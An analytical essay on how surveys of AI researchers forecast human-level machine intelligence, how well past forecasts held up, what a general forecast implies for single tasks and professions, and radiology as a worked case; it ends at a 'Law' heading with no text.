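The latest model-based forecasts depend on the judgement of a few people, while surveys collect the judgement of hundreds or thousands of AI researchers. These surveys are a main source of the belief that human-level machine intelligence will arrive around the middle of the century. Some of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

### The surveys behind the mid-century date

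Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year respondents saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of machines that can carry out most human professions. The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The 50 percent date varied between the four groups they asked:

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
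| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| People at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

The overall median was as early as 2040 largely because the AGI group, whose members are committed to building general AI, sent the most replies. The mean was later, at 2081, because answers could be as late as the year 5000 but no earlier than the present. Both figures exclude seven people who answered "never".

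Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed much larger groups about a harder milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task. The forecasts gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. A fourth survey, from December 2024, was not published until September 2026. It moved the date to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

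Müller and Bostrom warn that people tend to predict AI will arrive in about 25 years, no matter when they make the prediction. If the date always stays 25 years away, it gives no information about when AI will arrive. They also cite work by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and a colleague on how inaccurate such predictions often are. The table can be used to check whether surveys show the 25-year pattern. It includes two small conference polls that Müller and Bostrom describe and a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

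| Year asked | Milestone | Year for a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nobel-level research | 2045 | 36 |
| 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13 | Most professions | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | Every task (HLMI) | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | Every task (HLMI) | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | Every task (HLMI) | 2047 | 24 |
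| 2024 | Every task (HLMI) | 2042 | 18 |

The predicted waits for human-level machine intelligence range from 18 to 45 years, so these surveys don't follow the 25-year pattern. In the four surveys by Grace and colleagues, which kept the same definition, the wait shrank by 27 years over an eight-year period. The passing of time explains only eight of those 27 years.

Some experts still give mid-century dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). The institute asked about AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at up to five times the cost of a person. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the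 median predicted year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Those medians leave out the other 20 percent. Multiplying the two probabilities gives only about a 40 percent chance by 2050, and the experts' overall 50 percent date falls between 2050 and 2065. This is later than the 2042 date in Grace and colleagues' latest survey, even though this panel's milestone is easier because it excludes physical work. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, which may explain part of the difference.

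### How a survey becomes a date

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues invited everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and whose email address they could find. They offered $50 for about 16 minutes of work and described the topic vaguely, so that people with strong views would not be especially likely to take part. About 15 percent replied. Each respondent got a random selection of questions, and 1,714 gave usable answers about HLMI.

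Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. The other half gave the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. These are two ways of asking for the same probability curve, but the forecasts reached 50 percent after 17 years, in 2040, when people named years, and after 34 years, in 2057, when they named probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Grace and colleagues found the same kind of difference in 2016 and 2022. One possible reason is that listing 10, 20 and 40 years makes 40 years look like a normal time to wait, though the survey did not test this.

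A difference of 17 years is larger than the forecast's 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. The shift is still real, because Grace and colleagues used the same mix of questions in both years, and even the longer of the two 2023 waits is shorter than the combined wait from 2022. Comparisons between surveys are therefore more reliable than any single date from one survey.

Averaging everyone's probability curves also affects the published date, which is the year the average reaches 50 percent. Suppose 51 of 100 people are certain that HLMI will arrive in 2035, and the other 49 are certain of 2100. The average reaches 50 percent in 2035. If two people switch from 2035 to 2100, it doesn't reach 50 percent until 2100. Real answers are much more spread out, so the date moves more smoothly, but it can still hide large disagreements. The average also includes people who answer "never". If they make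 up a tenth of the total, the average among the others has to reach about 56 percent before the overall average reaches 50.

The survey respondents may not be the people who know most about AI. In a sample that Grace and colleagues checked, people working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among those who did not reply. Portfolio reports that researchers at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey too, because their companies now publish less at the venues the survey drew on. Expertise in AI also may not do much to improve forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. Respondents' forecasts did not differ significantly by time in the field or number of citations, but those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest.

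In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced its expert panel in *Introducing LEAP*, which reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute had actually asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate expected to get 55 percent of the vote may have a much better than 55 percent chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording. Its question about AGI avoids this mistake by asking directly for the probability that a majority will agree.

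Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, such as AI able to do half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. The choice of scenarios may still have influenced the answers, since a respondent who sees three fast scenarios may take the slowest as a cautious guess.

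### Jobs, tasks and the loop

The gap between the forecast dates for every task and for every occupation was 77 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned the two questions to different researchers, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. The two groups should have similar views on average, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference between the questions.

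The dates for single jobs show the same problem. Before asking about all occupations, Grace and colleagues asked when machines could fully take over the work of truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. Their chart of the results, which appears to run from the earliest date to the latest, places truck drivers and retail salespeople before HLMI and surgeons and AI researchers after it. But HLMI should by definition be able to do everything a surgeon or an AI researcher does.

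The late date for AI researchers matters most here because the recursive self-improvement argument depends on machines taking over AI research early. The date may be late partly because asking about occupations pushes every date later, but AI researcher came last even among the four jobs. Someone who expected automated research to set off rapid progress in other fields would have little reason to put it decades after truck driving. When respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, the largest number of answers fell in computing and mathematics, the category that includes their own work.

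The respondents may still have accepted part of the loop, since full automation of a job is a late milestone and AI can speed up research long before it replaces the last researcher. In the same survey, they gave at least a 50 percent chance that by 2028 AI could fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further to improve it) without human help. Opinion was also changing quickly. Among respondents who named years, the typical date for automating the job of AI researcher came about 22 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, compared with about six years for surgeons and almost no change for truck drivers. But the mid-century date evidently did not come from a belief that AI would soon take over AI research, so it doesn't support the recursive self-improvement argument. If the loop works, the date is probably too late.

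### Whether researchers expect an intelligence explosion

Grace and colleagues also asked about the loop directly, in the form of the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the 299 answers:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
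|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

The median respondent thought the recursive self-improvement argument had about an even chance of being correct. Other respondents assumed that HLMI exists and estimated how likely technological progress was to then become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten. Their median estimates were 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty. For machines vastly better than people at every profession, the median estimates were 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty.

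Most respondents therefore expected large effects eventually but not an explosion soon after HLMI. These questions all assume that AI already does nearly all research or every task. They leave out the earlier period, when a partly automated loop could make HLMI arrive sooner, so the answers can't show how much acceleration respondents included in the dates they predicted.

Interviews give a better idea of researchers' reasons than surveys do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over AI research. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth. Eleven researchers mentioned compute as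 a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen thought that coming up with or recognising good research ideas was a separate skill from carrying out the work, and often thought it would be harder to automate.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen similar objections fail before. Some sceptics replied that AI companies need to impress investors, and company researchers noted that people who believe in fast progress are more likely to join. One PhD student said, "I don't even think the majority of AI researchers even think about" the problem. Similarly, only 7.6 percent of respondents to the 2023 survey had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI might arrive.

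Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so their counts do not show how common each view is among AI researchers. The division they found still matters for interpreting the surveys. If company researchers expect automated research sooner and are underrepresented, the survey dates are later than a representative sample of AI researchers would give. Whether those dates are also less accurate depends on whether company researchers know more or are only more optimistic.

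### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasts for a single year are much easier to score. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people predicted how AI would do by the end of 2025, in a survey by the AI Digest. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
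| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

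The benchmark forecasts were good, although OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24 percent before some forecasters answered. The forecasters did worse on the other two measures, overestimating public concern about technology more than threefold and underestimating revenue by almost half. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, the forecasters' usual growth assumptions would have predicted at most about $19 billion.

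These forecasters were mostly early in their careers and expected HLMI unusually early, with a median of 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that, naively, their success at predicting benchmark scores would suggest that AI is on track for HLMI in 2030, but people who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted 2025 about equally well. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI, because they disagree about how much those scores matter.

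Other groups' forecasts were too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In the 2026 panel, the median expert expected that by the end of the year models would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Models were at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. The same experts expected models to reach eight hours in 2030. At a doubling time of five and a half months, the slower of the rates the AI Futures Project has used, models would reach that level around the end of 2026.

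In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, since what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a less favourable account of famous predictions. By September, five of the 11 on its list had an outcome, and only one had come true: that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The two accounts differ partly because a prediction that comes true six months late is a miss on the ledger but only a small error in Todd's terms. One of the four misses was that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025,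 and AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's code in May 2026. Another miss, Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, was much further off. The ledger deliberately collects the boldest claims, so its success rate doesn't show how accurate forecasts are in general.

### Task forecasts from 2023

The 2023 survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could, by choosing to, get AI to do it within a year. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50 percent chance of being feasible by 2033.

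The table compares six forecasts with the state of AI in late 2026. One forecast is for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Respondents expected this about 20 years after AI wrote a bestselling novel, and the chart places it just after HLMI, so the forecast date is around 2050.

| Task | Year for a 50% chance | By late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help | Around 2050 | Reached: AI solved one in 88 hours | Patel, quoted by Noahpinion |
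| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | By 2033 | Very probably reached: an OpenAI model won Olympiad gold in 2025 | Field and colleagues |
| Fine-tune a language model so that it scores better on a benchmark | By 2028 | Very probably reached: AI beat the human baseline on RE-Bench, which includes such problems | Epoch AI |
| Build a website that takes payments, from scratch | By 2028 | Probably reached: models did three-hour software tasks with 80% success in May | Forecasting Research Institute |
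| Study a given question in machine learning and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | After 2033 | Partly reached: Anthropic researchers give Claude ideas to test, but AI cannot yet do the most important research alone | Rodriguez |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | By 2033 | Not clearly reached: Erdil expects about human speed by the end of 2027 | Patel's debate with Erdil |

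The mathematics forecast was more than 20 years too late, and more recent forecasts were also too late. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over the 15 years, that is 4 percent a year, and it happened in the first year.

Most of the other entries are weaker evidence that the forecasts were wrong. If AI can do a task in 2026 that had a 50 percent date of 2028, it arrived only slightly early. The laundry forecast could still prove right, too early or too late. The dates before 2033 are also upper limits, so the errors may be smaller than they seem.

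Respondents also expected AI to fold laundry long before it solved a famous mathematical problem, but it seems to have solved such a problem first. AI training turned out to work better than many researchers expected on problems whose answers a computer can check.

### Whether the errors run in one direction

The earliest forecasts of human-level machine intelligence were too early, like I. J. Good's guess that it would arrive in 1978. But polls of researchers were often more cautious than the famous predictions. Müller and Bostrom report two such polls. In a poll of 67 computer scientists that Donald Michie published in 1973, 17 percent expected intelligence at adult human level in 20 years, and 25 percent expected it to take more than 50. In a poll at a 2006 conference that many leading AI researchers attended, 82 percent thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every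 aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it.

Since about 2022, forecasts of AI progress have more often been too late than too early. Each new survey by Grace and colleagues has also given an earlier date for HLMI than the last, by one year, then 13, then five. A good forecaster's revisions should not be predictable, since anyone who expects to move their date earlier next year should do so now. A run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that researchers react too slowly to progress.

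However, there have been only three revisions, and the largest followed a single surprising year, when ChatGPT appeared. Earlier revisions went in both directions. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, people from the 2016 survey who answered again in 2019 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076. By 2023, the dates for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey had also moved later, even though the date for HLMI had moved earlier.

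The recent forecasting errors are also not fully independent, because AI performance on benchmarks, mathematics and coding improved quickly for related reasons. All three have answers that are relatively easy to check. There is much less evidence that researchers have underestimated the pace of progress on physical work or on tasks where feedback takes months.

This limits how far the errors should move a forecast of HLMI, which arrives only when machines can do every task on the list. If AI solves mathematical problems 20 years earlier than forecast but learns to wire a house when forecast, the date of HLMI doesn't change. It changes only if the early successes help with the slow tasks, as they would if AI that is good at mathematics and coding sped up research on robots. Someone who thinks this unlikely can accept that researchers badly underestimated AI at mathematics and still expect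 HLMI around mid-century.

The record of past forecasts gives most readers a reason to put more probability on early dates than survey respondents do, while still allowing for late ones. A shift of a few years would be small compared with the existing uncertainty, since Grace and colleagues got dates 17 years apart when they asked the question in different ways.

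## What a general forecast implies about one professional task

A forecast of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sets a minimum probability for every single task, but no maximum. Because HLMI covers every task, it can't exist while lawyers are still better at reviewing contracts. For any task and any year:

chance that machines can do the task ≥ chance of HLMI

Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2035 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. To be consistent, the forecaster must give machines at least the same chances of being able to review contracts by those dates. But the forecaster could give contract review a 95 percent chance by 2035, or think that machines can do it already, without changing the HLMI forecast.

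This forecast therefore doesn't show that machines will be able to review contracts by 2035, since the chance could be as low as 20 percent. It also doesn't rule out their doing so before 2047, because that is the median date for finishing a whole list of tasks, not the earliest date for one of them.

### Checking forecasts against the minimum

The minimum depends on the same assumptions as the HLMI forecast. The survey dates, for example, apply only if nothing seriously disrupts science. A reader who sees a 10 percent chance of such a disruption, and thinks it would rule out HLMI by 2047, would lower the minimum for that year from 50 to 45 percent.

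By the same logic, a forecast for one task sets a maximum for the HLMI forecast. Someone who gives machines a 30 percent chance of being able to wire a new house by 2035 can't give HLMI a higher chance by then. A forecast for a very hard task can therefore be more informative about HLMI than an HLMI forecast is about an easy task.

Published forecasts sometimes fail this test. The table shows the dates by which respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues saw a 50 percent chance of AI being able to do each of several tasks.

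| Milestone | Year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Replicate a good machine learning paper | 2035 |
| Wire a new house | 2040 |
| Research and write a good machine learning paper | 2042 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 |
| Every task (HLMI) | 2047 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 |

The last date looks inconsistent because it puts one task after HLMI, the milestone that includes every task. This may not be a strict contradiction, since HLMI only requires machines to outperform human workers, who had not solved most of these problems either. The survey's late dates for surgeons and AI researchers are harder to reconcile with its date for HLMI. Each respondent may have been consistent, but anyone who accepts all the published dates together will hold inconsistent forecasts.

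### Definitions that remove the minimum

If "human-level" covers only most tasks, a general forecast sets no minimum probability for any single task. Machines could meet Müller and Bostrom's definition, which covers most human professions, and still be unable to draft a contract, because law might be one of the professions left over. Muehlhauser's stricter version still covers only 95 percent of occupations, so a forecaster could be certain that machines will reach it and still see no chance that they will be able to do a particular occupation.

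A forecaster who doesn't know which occupations would be left over can still make a rough estimate. Once the milestone is reached, a randomly chosen occupation has at least a 95 percent chance of being one that machines have mastered, so a 20 percent chance of the milestone implies at least a 19 percent chance for that occupation. If the milestone is only a bare majority of occupations, the figure drops to about 10 percent. But people usually know something about the occupation in question. Surgery needs skilled hands, for example, so it is more likely than a random occupation to be in the last 5 percent.

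The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 set no minimum for contract review, because the definition covers only AI research.

### Why one task can come long before the rest

HLMI arrives only when machines can do every task on the list. If machines have a 90 percent chance of being able to do each of ten tasks by 2035, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that they can do all ten by then is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. A forecaster can therefore be confident about each task individually and still think that HLMI will probably come after 2035.

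The gap in dates can be just as large. If each of the ten tasks becomes possible at a random time over 20 years, the first becomes possible after less than two years on average, and the last after about 18.

Real tasks aren't independent, because one improvement in AI often helps with many of them. If the ten tasks always succeeded or failed together, the chance of all ten succeeding would be 90 percent instead of 35. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) gives some evidence that tasks are connected. It covers more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, a database of what American workers do, and finds broad improvement across text-based work instead of sudden jumps in a few places. If 6,000 tasks were independent and each had a 99.9 percent chance of success, the chance of all of them succeeding would be only about 0.2 percent, so assuming independence would make HLMI look almost impossible. Physical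 work may be less closely connected to the rest.

The solution to a mathematics problem in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) came 24 years before the date the survey had forecast for that task. A strict judge might not count it, because the survey specified no further human input, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026) reports that researchers passed ideas between teams of AI agents. The survey's HLMI forecast gave 10 percent by 2027, which implied at least a 10 percent chance that AI would complete this task by then. That minimum was correct, but it was no indication that the task would be completed so early.

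Two months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

A success like this should raise the chance of HLMI, but perhaps not by much. In the example with ten independent tasks, completing one raises the chance of completing all ten from 35 to 39 percent. The increase is larger if the success is also evidence that the other tasks are easier than people thought.

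How hard a task is for people is also a poor guide to when AI will be able to do it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which 758 consultants did much better with an AI model on tasks that it could handle, but worse on a similarly hard task that it could not. That model is now out of date, and the paper recommends repeating any test that AI has failed whenever a new model comes out.

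### Tasks and whole jobs

If a lawyer spends 30 percent of the week reviewing contracts and AI takes over all of it, the lawyer can handle about 1.4 times as much work as before (1 ÷ 0.7). The firm might then employ fewer lawyers or take on more clients. Either way, someone still has to find out what a client wants, negotiate with the other side and notice when a contract that looks routine is unusual.

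If "every task" includes every task in a job, the minimum probability from an HLMI forecast applies to the whole job. But Grace and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable. The HLMI forecast implies at least a 50 percent chance that machines will be able to do a whole job by 2047, while the forecast for full automation of labor doesn't imply a 50 percent chance until 2116. A reader who asks about lawyers instead of contract review therefore has to choose between the two forecasts.

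### Average quality and reliability

On average, an AI system might find more problem clauses in contracts than a lawyer, but misread who owes the money in one contract out of 200. The AI would have the better average score, yet a firm might not let it work unchecked, because that one mistake could cost more than finding all those clauses saved.

Small error rates also build up over long pieces of work. If a job has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result, an AI that gets each step right 98 percent of the time would complete the whole job correctly only 67 percent of the time (0.98^20). To succeed 99 percent of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.95 percent of the time.

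*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared this formula with 23,392 attempts by ten AI models. One model completed 76 percent of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicted 33 percent, but the model completed 22 percent. The study suggests that AI agents tend to persist in a mistake instead of recovering. But average success across all ten models fell only from 76 to 51 percent between the same two lengths, a smaller drop than the formula would predict. The formula is therefore a rough guide that can overestimate or underestimate success.

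METR's time horizons also depend on the reliability required, and are usually given for a 50 percent success rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a model runs the same risk of failure in each minute that a task would take a person. If so, its horizon at 80 percent success is about a third of its horizon at 50 percent.

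Later analyses fitted a more flexible curve, in which the risk can change as the task goes on. For a required success rate q:

horizon at q = horizon at 50% × (ln(1/q) ÷ ln 2)^(1/κ)

The risk is constant if κ (kappa) is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites estimates of κ from 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, and reports that Ord has given up the idea of a constant risk. The table applies the formula to a model with a 10-hour horizon at 50 percent.

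| Success rate required | κ = 1 | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2.8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 5 minutes | 31 seconds |

These are extrapolations, and at 99 percent they differ by a factor of 17. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also warns that the horizon for unsupervised work, which needs near-perfect reliability, is far shorter and much less certain than the usual figure.

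*Within-task hazards of AI agents* adds that these curves can't distinguish a failure risk that falls during each task from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. If an AI system fails at random on 2 percent of contracts, a firm has to check all of them, but if it always fails on the same unusual kinds of contract, the firm can send those to a lawyer and trust the AI with the rest. Running the AI several times on each contract would help show which is true.

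AI doesn't have to be perfect, because lawyers make mistakes too and HLMI only requires machines to do better than they do. The minimum from an HLMI forecast covers reliability only if "better" includes avoiding rare but serious errors, rather than just higher average quality.

### Adoption and work that requires a person

HLMI forecasts concern feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues counted a single task as feasible if a laboratory could get AI to do it within a year, so machines could be "able" to review contracts before anyone had built a product that does so.

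AI can also be used for years with little measurable effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. They may underestimate AI, as other forecasters have, but the survey shows why one can't infer a change in a profession directly from a change in what machines can do.

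Adoption can also come before machines outperform people. A firm might use an AI system that does worse work than a lawyer if the system costs a hundredth as much, especially for contracts that nobody would otherwise review. An HLMI forecast therefore gives neither an earliest nor a latest date for adoption.

Some work may stay with people however good machines become. The definition of HLMI makes an exception for work like jury service, and a client going through a divorce might also want advice from a person. HLMI doesn't remove any legal requirement that a lawyer sign a document, although one lawyer might then sign a hundred machine-written documents a day.

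Forecasting whether a particular firm will hand its contract review to AI requires estimating these steps separately. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI can do the work by 2035. If it can, there is a 70 percent chance that it is reliable enough, then an 80 percent chance that the rules and clients allow it, and then a 60 percent chance that the firm has adopted it by 2035. Multiplying these gives about 27 percent, even though the forecaster is fairly confident about the technology.

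### Narrow and broad capabilities

The self-improvement loop might also produce abilities poorly suited to professional work. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of narrow and broad capabilities, only the narrow ones, which help with AI research, feed back into the loop.

The loop speeds up if a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency, A, makes A improve more than 1 percent faster. This effect includes both A's direct effect on further research and its effect through narrow capabilities. The condition doesn't include broad capabilities, so AI research could accelerate no matter how slowly AI got better at drafting contracts.

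The growth rate of broad capabilities is the growth rate of A multiplied by their elasticity, which is the percentage by which they rise when A rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity falls as A rises, broad capabilities may not accelerate even though A does. In the table, a 1 percent rise in A makes A improve 1.2 percent faster, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^0.2. The figures show how growth rates have changed by the time A has risen 1,000-fold.

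| Fall in the elasticity with each doubling of A | Growth rate of A | Growth rate of broad capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times as high | 4 times as high |
| 7% | 4 times as high | 2 times as high |
| 29% | 4 times as high | one eighth as high |

In the last row, AI research gets four times faster while progress in other work almost stops. A shortage of data in other fields could cause this.

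Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities alone is more likely in the near term than one in broad capabilities. They expect it mainly in software, games, mathematics and other areas where computers can check the results. They also call the sharp division between narrow and broad capabilities a strong simplification, since progress in one could spread to the other.

The evidence so far doesn't settle which row is closest to the truth. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily with training compute, which fits the first row, but the index consists of benchmarks, and most professional work is harder to grade. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* provides better evidence because it found broad gains on realistic work tasks, with workers evaluating the results. Recent progress is therefore unlikely to have been purely narrow. But the study covers text-based tasks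 and appeared in April 2026, so it can't show whether progress on those tasks has matched the faster progress that METR later found at Anthropic.

### From automated research to every profession

The opposing argument is that a purely narrow phase would be short, because AI able to do research could learn any profession quickly:

1. AI takes over AI research.
2. The automated researchers find an algorithm that lets a model learn from a few examples while it works, much as a trainee does.
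3. The model learns law or medicine from the same books, cases and corrections that people learn from.
4. The company makes as many copies of the trained model as its computers can run.

If this is right, a forecast of automated AI research does set a minimum for other professions:

chance of the profession by year Y + n ≥ chance of automated research by year Y × chance that AI then learns the profession within n years

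Jack Clark gives a 60 percent chance that AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Someone who accepts that forecast, and thinks such AI would have a 90 percent chance of learning contract law within five years, must give at least a 54 percent chance that AI will learn contract law by the end of 2033. For someone who accepts the same forecast but puts the chance of learning contract law at 10 percent, the minimum is 6 percent.

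The argument assumes that skill at AI research is enough to find the new learning algorithm, a question Cunningham and colleagues leave open.

Human researchers may be a poor guide to whether this assumption holds. Someone who can do AI research could probably learn to review contracts within a few years, but human researchers have many broad abilities before they start doing research, and AI may not. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems yet struggle to plan a wedding. A person who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could probably plan one, so an achievement that shows general ability in a person may not show it in a machine.

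What the automation of AI research would imply about other professions also depends on what that research requires. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found preliminary evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that real AI research involves ambiguous goals and long waits to learn whether an improvement worked. Lawyers and doctors face the same difficulties. If AI has to learn to handle them before it can automate research, automation may take longer, but the resulting AI will already have much of what other professions need. If AI can get around them, for example by running huge numbers of experiments with measurable results, it may automate research sooner but be less prepared for other work. Someone who argues that research will be automated very early and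 that automation will then spread quickly to every profession therefore has to explain why getting around these difficulties in research would also lead to that quick spread.

The argument also assumes that AI can get enough feedback in each profession. In contract drafting, a bad clause may do no harm until a dispute years later, and many contracts are confidential. AI could instead learn from lawyers' corrections, which come much sooner. That might be enough to match those lawyers, but AI would need other feedback to learn about mistakes they don't notice.

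## Forecasts for particular professions and what was measured

Some forecasters have predicted what would happen to a single profession instead of forecasting human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The best-known examples concern radiology, law and software engineering.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years (by 2021), though he allowed that it might take ten (until late 2026).

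Hinton was extrapolating from the rapid improvement of neural networks since 2012 at recognising objects in photographs. He also expected them to learn from far more scans than any radiologist could see.

In 2017 Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues trained a network called CheXNet on about 100,000 chest X-rays and compared it with four radiologists on 420 images. The network scored 0.435 at detecting pneumonia and the radiologists averaged 0.387, on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A year later John Zech and colleagues found that such networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals they had not been trained on. The networks could identify which hospital an image came from, and pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals, so they could predict it partly from the hospital instead of the patient's lungs.

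A randomised trial in Swedish breast screening gives stronger evidence. Two radiologists normally read each scan there. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) assigned about 80,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which AI rated each scan and sent most of them to a single radiologist. Screening detected 244 cancers in the AI-supported group and 203 in the other, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI-supported group. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial did not test whether AI could replace radiologists.

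Hospitals wanted more radiologists. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists' average pay was 48 percent higher than in 2015. She cites a study in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time reading images. If AI took over all that reading and nothing else changed, one radiologist could do the work that about 1.6 do now.

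Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That seems about right for image reading, since AI can now do a good part of it for some kinds of scan. His advice about training radiologists was much worse, because it assumed they would have nothing to do once a machine could read scans well.

### Law

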